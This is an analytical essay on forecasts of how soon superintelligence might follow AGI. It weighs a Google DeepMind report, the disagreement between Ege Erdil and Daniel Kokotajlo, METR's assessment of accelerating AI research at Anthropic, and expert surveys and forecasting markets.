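Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median forecast is much use to decision-makers, and an example shows why. Suppose effective compute is equally likely to grow 5-fold, 8-fold or 11-fold a year. Over ten years it would grow about 10 million, 1 billion or 26 billion times. The median is 1 billion and the mean is 9 billion. Someone who planned for the median would underestimate growth by a factor of 24 in the fast case and overestimate it by a factor of 110 in the slow one.

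This is a good argument against planning for a single quantity, but not against stating a probability. If superintelligence required a 100-million-fold increase and the three cases were equally likely, the probability of reaching it within ten years would be two-thirds, since two of the cases include an increase that large. That number would be useful even though the cases are far apart. A probability is hard to state because nobody knows how large an increase superintelligence requires or how likely each case is.

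Genewein and colleagues recommend using several quantitative models instead of one, revising the forecasts often, and tracking measurable indicators such as the cost of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and how much people still contribute to AI research. Simulations could show in advance which indicator values would distinguish one scenario from another. This would make it harder for forecasters to interpret each new result as consistent with what they already believed.

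They also recommend weighting the models by plausibility. Anyone who does this has to decide how much to believe each model, and can then combine the models' forecasts into a probability, which is the kind of number that Genewein and colleagues do not give.

The companies also control some of the most important indicators, such as METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points, and that it had an interest in showing acceleration because it was about to go public.

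### From "cannot be ruled out" to "many roads"

In the report's abstract, Genewein and colleagues write that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI progress will continue to accelerate over the next years. They use the same phrase for the possibility that fundamental shortcomings of today's methods will soon become apparent. The phrase only implies a probability above zero, so people with very different forecasts could truthfully use it about the same event. For example, Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

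In the report's conclusion, Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that progress would stall exactly at the human level, because that would require several bottlenecks to be hard limits. With low confidence, they think it more likely that AI will either level off before AGI or go fairly smoothly from AGI to "(weak) ASI". They add that reaching ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

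"From AGI to ASI" considers it more likely that AI either levels off before AGI or goes on to superintelligence than that it stalls at AGI. This does not strictly imply that superintelligence is probable once AGI exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI levels off before AGI, a 20 percent chance that it goes on to superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance that it stalls at AGI. The first two outcomes together are more likely than the third, but the probability of superintelligence given AGI is only 20/50, or 40 percent. The paper's remarks about stalling suggest a higher figure. The paper also doesn't define "weak" ASI, which may fall short of its demanding standard for ASI.

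The wording is more confident in *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched in September 2026. There, the transition sounds more like something that is coming than something that can't be ruled out. Genewein begins by saying that several technological routes to superintelligence are taking shape and that the subject is "shifting from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance questions". The page's short description asks how "we" will navigate the transition from AGI to ASI, and the last section is called "The many roads to ASI".

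The essay is for a wider audience, and a short introduction has less room for qualifications, which may explain the difference. New evidence is probably not the reason, because the essay came out only eight days after the report's latest revision. Genewein also includes a section on *cognitive industrialisation*, the report's term for a future in which companies automate mental work on a large scale because AI has become cheap, even if the best models have stopped improving. A government could reasonably prepare for that future without first deciding how likely superintelligence is.

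### What readers have to guess

Genewein and colleagues give no probability, so journalists can't quote one in a headline without its conditions, as happened with the date in AI 2027. A number would also have made a rough judgement look like a measurement, and the fourteen coauthors may not have agreed on one anyway.

The disadvantage of omitting probabilities is that readers supply their own. Minute Mirror's *After AGI, What Comes Next?* describes human-level AI as "the starting gun" when summarizing the report, while Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity* calls the report's picture "deflationary". Neither summary captures the uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues do not predict that superintelligence will follow AGI, and they explicitly leave open an intelligence explosion. Even a wide range, such as a 20 to 80 percent chance of superintelligence within twenty years of AGI, would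 have prevented some of these misunderstandings.

Genewein and colleagues could have given odds without breaking with Google DeepMind's usual practice. In the company's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. But his forecast covers the first step, for which current systems provide more evidence. Someone could reasonably give odds for that step and feel unable to give them for the last one.

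Google DeepMind also has a commercial interest in how people see this subject. When it advertised for a researcher to study what comes after AGI, 404 Media wrote that companies were at least still signaling that they believed AGI was achievable. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that AGI is close. Such statements can help attract investors and staff. Leaving out a probability of superintelligence avoids two problems, since a high one might also attract regulation and a low one might make the company's spending harder to justify.

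That does not show that commercial interests influenced the report. "From AGI to ASI" cites uncertainty as the reason for giving no probabilities, discusses obstacles to the company's own plans at length, and acknowledges that governance can steer AI development as well as slow it. A developer's perspective is easier to see in the report's list of bottlenecks, which includes a deliberate slowdown alongside shortages of data and energy. The report also calls coordinated international governance "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". A slowdown is an obstacle for a company trying to build more capable AI, but a government deciding whether to adopt one as policy needs to know how likely superintelligence is with and without it.

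## November 2026: two researchers, the same evidence, and odds of 10–20% and over 50%

Google DeepMind's report gives no odds, but Ege Erdil, one of the company's researchers, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent in a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thinks it is more than 50 percent likely.

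Erdil described a demanding version of the event, in which AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months while the supply of real-world data and the stock of chips stay roughly fixed. In introducing the discussion, Patel says Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to the looser event mentioned earlier, that AIs will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. An AI like that would count as AGI by the AI Futures Project's definition, but not necessarily as ASI.

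Both figures are judgements that could be bet on. If a ticket paid a dollar if an explosion happened, Erdil should be glad to sell it for 35 cents and Kokotajlo glad to buy it. Their jobs may also affect their views. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for a scenario with a very fast takeoff. Erdil's employer sells AI and could gain from either excitement or calm about superintelligence, so it's hard to say which way his job would bias him.

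The two have disagreed for years. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil recalled a 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the longest of their three timelines was about three times the middle one, which was about three times the shortest. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected to wait until 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion was implausible. His median forecast for full automation, apparently of work in general, is now 2040.

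### The step where they part

Kokotajlo assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down. His argument then has three links:

1. Companies fully automate AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029.
2. Progress accelerates, more likely than not by a lot.
3. The weaknesses of current AI, such as its need for far more data than people require, disappear fairly quickly.

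Suppose, for illustration, that the three links have probabilities of 80, 70 and 90 percent. Their product is about 50 percent, roughly the minimum for Kokotajlo's forecast. If Erdil accepted the first and third probabilities, his overall estimate of 15 percent would imply only about 21 percent for the second link.

Erdil said that the main difference between him and Kokotajlo is how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", and that the evidence isn't good enough for high confidence in one. This is the fourth step in the five-step chain, that the speed-up lasts. Erdil probably also expects full automation later than Kokotajlo does, so the second link may not explain the whole gap.

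Taken literally, Erdil's figure is not especially low. In the Forethought simulation, ten years of progress in under a year had a probability of about 20 percent, assuming AI had already automated the research. Erdil gives a faster explosion nearly as high a probability without assuming automation. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore much harder to derive from that simulation than Erdil's.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

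The most important new evidence in November came from METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

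The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score rose about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

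ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as fast as last year. METR's claim is narrower. It covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how progress on those relates to wider ability.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The assessment is therefore evidence that research is speeding up (the third step) while automation (the second) is still incomplete.

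Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some weight because its staff saw the data and because the result surprised many people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

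Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires a doubled pace that AI plausibly caused. The company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the doubling

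In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. No one credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then.

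This is a serious rival to METR's account, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR says it has reasons beyond the index for blaming AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This fits the data quite well too. A jump from a larger model says little about automated research, while a lasting change in slope says more.

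Computing power for experiments is another possible cause. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies the overall pace by 1.24 even if AI contributes nothing extra. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have helped here, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

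### How much faster the researchers are

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose that better software used to supply half of all progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the rate of software progress requires researchers to work nine (3²) times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required speedup is now about ten. She means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than having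 ten times as many researchers.

Other estimates are much lower. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, they would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard formula. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that hardly anyone needs. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

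At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are 1.3 times as fast. The last column of the table uses Greenblatt's rough rule, which Kwa quotes, that research speed rises as labour speed to the power 0.55.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up of researchers | Implied speed-up of research |
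|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI researchers would trade for newer AI (Tadepalli) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Code merged at Anthropic (Kwa) | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| What a doubled overall pace would require (Cotra) | 10 times | 3.5 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | 12 times | 3.9 times |

Cotra worked backwards from the doubling to get her figure, so it is not independent evidence of a doubling. The poll results are consistent with her figure, but the polls consisted of emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

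People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. In February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but called its new data only very weak evidence of how much. That May, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey also provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing. People may also use AI for quick extra tasks that add little value, a problem METR tried to address in its own survey.

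Tadepalli also tested the high figures. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91 percent of its experiment compute to keep that speedup. Few researchers would probably accept that trade. But the OpenAI survey compared new AI with older AI that was already useful, so the figure of 1.3 understates AI's total effect. A figure between Kwa's and Cotra's seems possible, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine it.

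### What other companies report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

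This is good evidence that a company can automate a lot of coding (part of the second step) without a visible acceleration (the third), though it may only mean that Google DeepMind was behind. Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the company's recent releases. He argues that if internal AI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage, Google DeepMind should not have been able to catch up.

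The News International then reported on an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark and the October report may both be right, because the situation could have changed in a few weeks, or AI could have done much of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace. Without a new figure for the index, the interview is weak evidence of acceleration.

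Outsiders can check the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, or roughly four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Two strong models in one month suggest that progress is faster across the industry, but the index can't show whether AI assistance, more chips or a new training method was responsible.

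Usage figures bear more directly on automation. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which would fit Kokotajlo's first link.

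### Choosing experiments and finding better algorithms

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of research that humans seemed most likely to keep doing. It gave AI eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill could not decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

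This is strong evidence for the second step, and it weakens the argument that a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion. Computing power has an exponent of 0.45 in Greenblatt's rule, so getting 2.3 times as much out of every chip would make research about 1.5 times as fast. But eight tasks small enough for an outside test may be a poor guide to experiments near the size of the largest models, where a mistake costs far more.

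A week after the discussion, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high.

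Kaplan's account makes a software-driven explosion more plausible, because it means large gains do not require ever larger training runs. It also lowers the speed-up that Cotra's calculation requires. If software supplied 80 percent of past progress instead of half, it would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate of progress, and researchers would have to work about five times as fast instead of nine. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Erdil's view, because the number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

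### One doubling doesn't show what happens next

METR estimates a single change in pace, with the index rising along one line until October 2025 and along a steeper line afterwards. If that steeper line continued, Anthropic would make two years' worth of its old progress every year, which is very fast but not an explosion. Progress accelerates only if the line keeps getting steeper, and it takes at least two doublings to tell whether the second took less time than the first.

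Cotra's reasoning also allows for research to speed up and then stop accelerating. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, so a company whose AI improves every month could still see a constant pace for a long time. In the Forethought model, whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether r is above 1. A measured speed-up is not enough to determine that, since research can speed up at first whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

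Suppose a forecaster gives full automation by 2029 a 40 percent chance, and an intelligence explosion a 25 percent chance if automation happens. The chance of both is then 10 percent. After reading METR's report, she raises the first figure to 80 percent, which doubles the chance of both to 20 percent. Even if she became certain of automation, the chance of both could not exceed 25 percent unless she also changed her mind about what follows it.

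The public finding closest to that question comes from METR, which saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This should raise the odds of a lasting speed-up somewhat. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck that appears only after full automation might not be visible beforehand.

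Kokotajlo's last link has even less evidence behind it. Tadepalli notes that the AI Futures Project used METR's findings to estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. People who expect this to happen much later often think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's measurements at Anthropic don't help estimate how long collecting that data would take.

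### Can AI research be checked like mathematics?

Patel also has a separate argument for fast progress. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, above all in mathematics, where it went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research is checkable in the same way, because a new training method either improves models or doesn't. He now expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

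He acknowledges that AI has proved theorems without showing much ability to invent new fields of mathematics. In his view this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI that kept combining known ideas and testing each combination might find many such improvements.

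A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that a researcher has to define a measure before anyone can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into tests that a system can't cheat. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists measures that already exist. The basic one is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others are how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could discover general relativity from texts written before 1700.

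Patel adds that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for writing and images. He also paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through better filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

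The argument is convincing for predicting text and for making training cheaper. It is weaker for the abilities that current AI lacks, because no agreed test exists for good judgement or for learning a job over several months. This is the evaluation bottleneck that Genewein and colleagues describe. Checking a new training method may also take thousands of chips for weeks, while a computer can check a mathematical proof with very little computation. Experiments would therefore still be scarce, so Patel's argument supports automation better than it supports an explosion with a fixed number of chips.

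### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano gives higher near-term odds than Erdil. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he said there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything.

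A one-in-three chance each year would come to 56 percent over two years and 70 percent over three. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent over three years is equivalent to only 3 to 7 percent a year. A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, but the comparison shows that Christiano's estimate is at least as far from Erdil's as Kokotajlo's is.

The condition matters a good deal. If there were a 25 percent chance of a slowdown, and only a 5 percent chance of superintelligence within the year in that case, the overall figure would be 26 percent instead of 33. The 25 and 5 percent are invented, but Christiano takes the possibility of a slowdown seriously and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kokotajlo's forecast has a similar condition, while Erdil stated none for his.

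### What to watch in 2027

If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that alone will not settle the dispute. Suppose a reader considers two views equally credible. On the first, the chance that AI outperforms every expert by the end of 2027 is 50 percent, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. On the second, it is 5 percent. Her credence in the first view should fall from 50 to 34 percent if no such AI arrives by then, and rise to 91 percent if it does.

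Some measurements would be more informative because they test separate steps:

| What to measure | Result that should raise Erdil's odds | Result that should lower Kokotajlo's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on its index, now about 29 points a year | It doubles again while experiment compute stays on trend | It stays near 29 although AI leads most of the research |
| Share of research that AI leads | A company runs its whole research programme without human researchers | The share levels off because people still choose the direction |
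| Progress with a fixed number of chips | Each gain takes less time than the one before | More AI researchers add little unless they get more chips |
| Learning in unfamiliar fields | AI learns new work from about as much experience as a person needs | AI automates AI research but still needs vast amounts of data elsewhere |

The third row matters most because it concerns the step where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. If research sped up threefold at a company that was also tripling its experiment compute, Erdil could reasonably leave his odds unchanged. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that case from a speedup without extra compute unless companies published their experiment compute figures.

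Erdil also expects 2027 to bring AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His forecast of full automation around 2040 already takes these advances into account, so it should not change much if they happen. They would be a stronger reason to revise it if they came in the first months of the year.

The first row may become difficult to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's follow-up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Unless someone builds harder tests, a flat line in late 2027 could mean either that progress has slowed or that the benchmarks are too easy to measure it.

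## Expert surveys on the last step, and how AI forecasters have scored

Erdil and Kokotajlo have both spent years thinking about intelligence explosions. Many of the hundreds of AI researchers who answer surveys have probably thought about them much less. Several surveys since 2012 have included questions about what would follow human-level AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The overall median probability of superintelligence was 10 percent within two years of human-level AI and 75 percent within thirty, but the answers differed greatly between groups.

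| Group | Answers | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Participants of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

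Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall figure of 75 percent, because they made up 20 percent of the people invited but 42 percent of those who answered. The average of the four groups' thirty-year medians is 70 percent when weighted by answers and 62 percent when weighted by invitations. Averaging medians is crude, but it suggests that a more even response would have lowered the overall figure. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 most cited researchers were leading experts in AI. Their median estimate for superintelligence within thirty years was 50 percent.

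Some people refused to take part because they rejected the idea behind the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three are too few to settle this, and the comparison did not cover the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

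The respondents also disagreed widely. Their mean estimate for thirty years was 62 percent, well below the median, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so a sizeable minority must have given very low probabilities.

### The same answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The team had asked similar questions in 2016 and 2022. Their definition of human-level AI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 randomly chosen respondents answered each question about what would follow human-level AI.

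| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

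The argument in the last row is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer is "about even", but respondents disagreed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full 2016 results, in which 29 percent of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

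Respondents gave explosive progress within thirty years a higher probability (80 percent) than AI vastly better than humans (60 percent). These answers are consistent if some respondents expect millions of roughly human-level AIs to speed up technology without any AI becoming superintelligent. The 60 percent figure is therefore the one to use for the probability of superintelligence.

These answers are surprisingly stable. Between 2022 and 2023 the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, while every figure for the last step stayed the same. Perhaps respondents thought that the new chatbots brought AGI closer without changing what would follow it. Or people with no firm view on an unfamiliar question may tend to choose the same round numbers. Either way, the matching results of the three surveys should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

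For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The participants largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous AI developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Twenty of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though a person can hold that view and still think an intelligence explosion fairly unlikely.

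### What forecasting sites add

On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people can revise their answers at any time, the user casens (2021) asked how long the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would be, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. In late October 2025 the median answer was about 33 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 9 months to 11 years. The median had been 42 months when 283 people had answered and 30 months when 320 had. Even when the median was 30 months, the forecast gave a 12 percent chance that the gap would be longer than fifty years.

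The Metaculus forecast implies a probability of between 25 and 50 percent for superintelligence within two years of AGI, far above the 10 percent in the surveys of researchers. Metaculus starts from "weak" AGI, a single system that passes a list of specific tests, while the surveys start from a machine that already beats people at everything. The gap should be longer from weak AGI, which would make the Metaculus probability lower, so the more likely explanation is that different people answered. The Metaculus question can also stay open until 2150, so forecasters who expect a long gap may never receive a score.

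A similar Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, concerns a "superintelligent oracle". The median forecast was 22 months, about a third shorter than the median for a superintelligent AI. An oracle may be easier to build because it only has to answer questions, but fewer people had answered this question, and the two groups of forecasters may have differed.

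On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *Will six months or fewer elapse between when Manifold declares the achievement* bet on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months. The question resolves entirely on users' opinions. Each month, users vote on whether weak AGI exists and, in a separate poll, on whether weak superintelligence exists. The count starts in the first month in which more people vote yes than no on AGI. If seven or more months pass before superintelligence also gets a majority, the question resolves no. Neither poll defines its term, except to say that the system need not be able to handle physical objects, so traders have to predict how Manifold's users will apply the two terms.

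The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, defines AGI much more exactly. To qualify, a system must beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median date for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050. That forecast covers the first step of the chain, not the last, but anyone who accepts it should expect to wait decades before the last step can begin.

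### Who answers, and to which wording

A survey's result can change severalfold depending on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard with the researchers in the 2023 survey. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The audience's median was 50 percent before the event, and the researchers' was 5 percent. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, although the questions were worded slightly differently and more than two years passed between the surveys.

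Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took the 2023 survey. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. But this check can only compare traits known for everyone invited, so it can't show whether people who find superintelligence absurd were less likely to respond.

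Small changes in wording moved the answers even within this one sample. The survey's date for machines that can do every *task* was 2047, and its date for every *occupation* was 2116. These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though two differences between the questions might have contributed. The task question assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and similar jobs.

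The answer format also affects forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a 50 percent chance only after 34 years. All the survey questions about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence use fixed periods of two and thirty years. If the format has the same effect there, the same respondents would have forecast a faster last step by naming a date.

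Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and people who had seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are probably less easily influenced by how a question is asked, but the difference between 50 and 60 percent in such a survey is too small to rely on.

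### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score answers about the last step yet, but many forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. In the 2022 tournament that Williams cites, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters in that tournament gave lower estimates than experts on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

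Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2.3 percent scores 0.95 here, close to the worst possible 1, while a forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.49.

Even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 2.3 percent chance to an event that then happens, so several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and did so again in the 2023 round, but were still more accurate than AI experts.

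The largest errors were in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that when the same project repeated the survey in December 2024, the median date was about 2054, slightly later than before. In a 2025 LEAP survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Williams notes that AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of these problems in September 2026.

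### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent comparison of different kinds of forecaster. It compares about 18 months of predictions with the results. Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and some of the forecasts were his own.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
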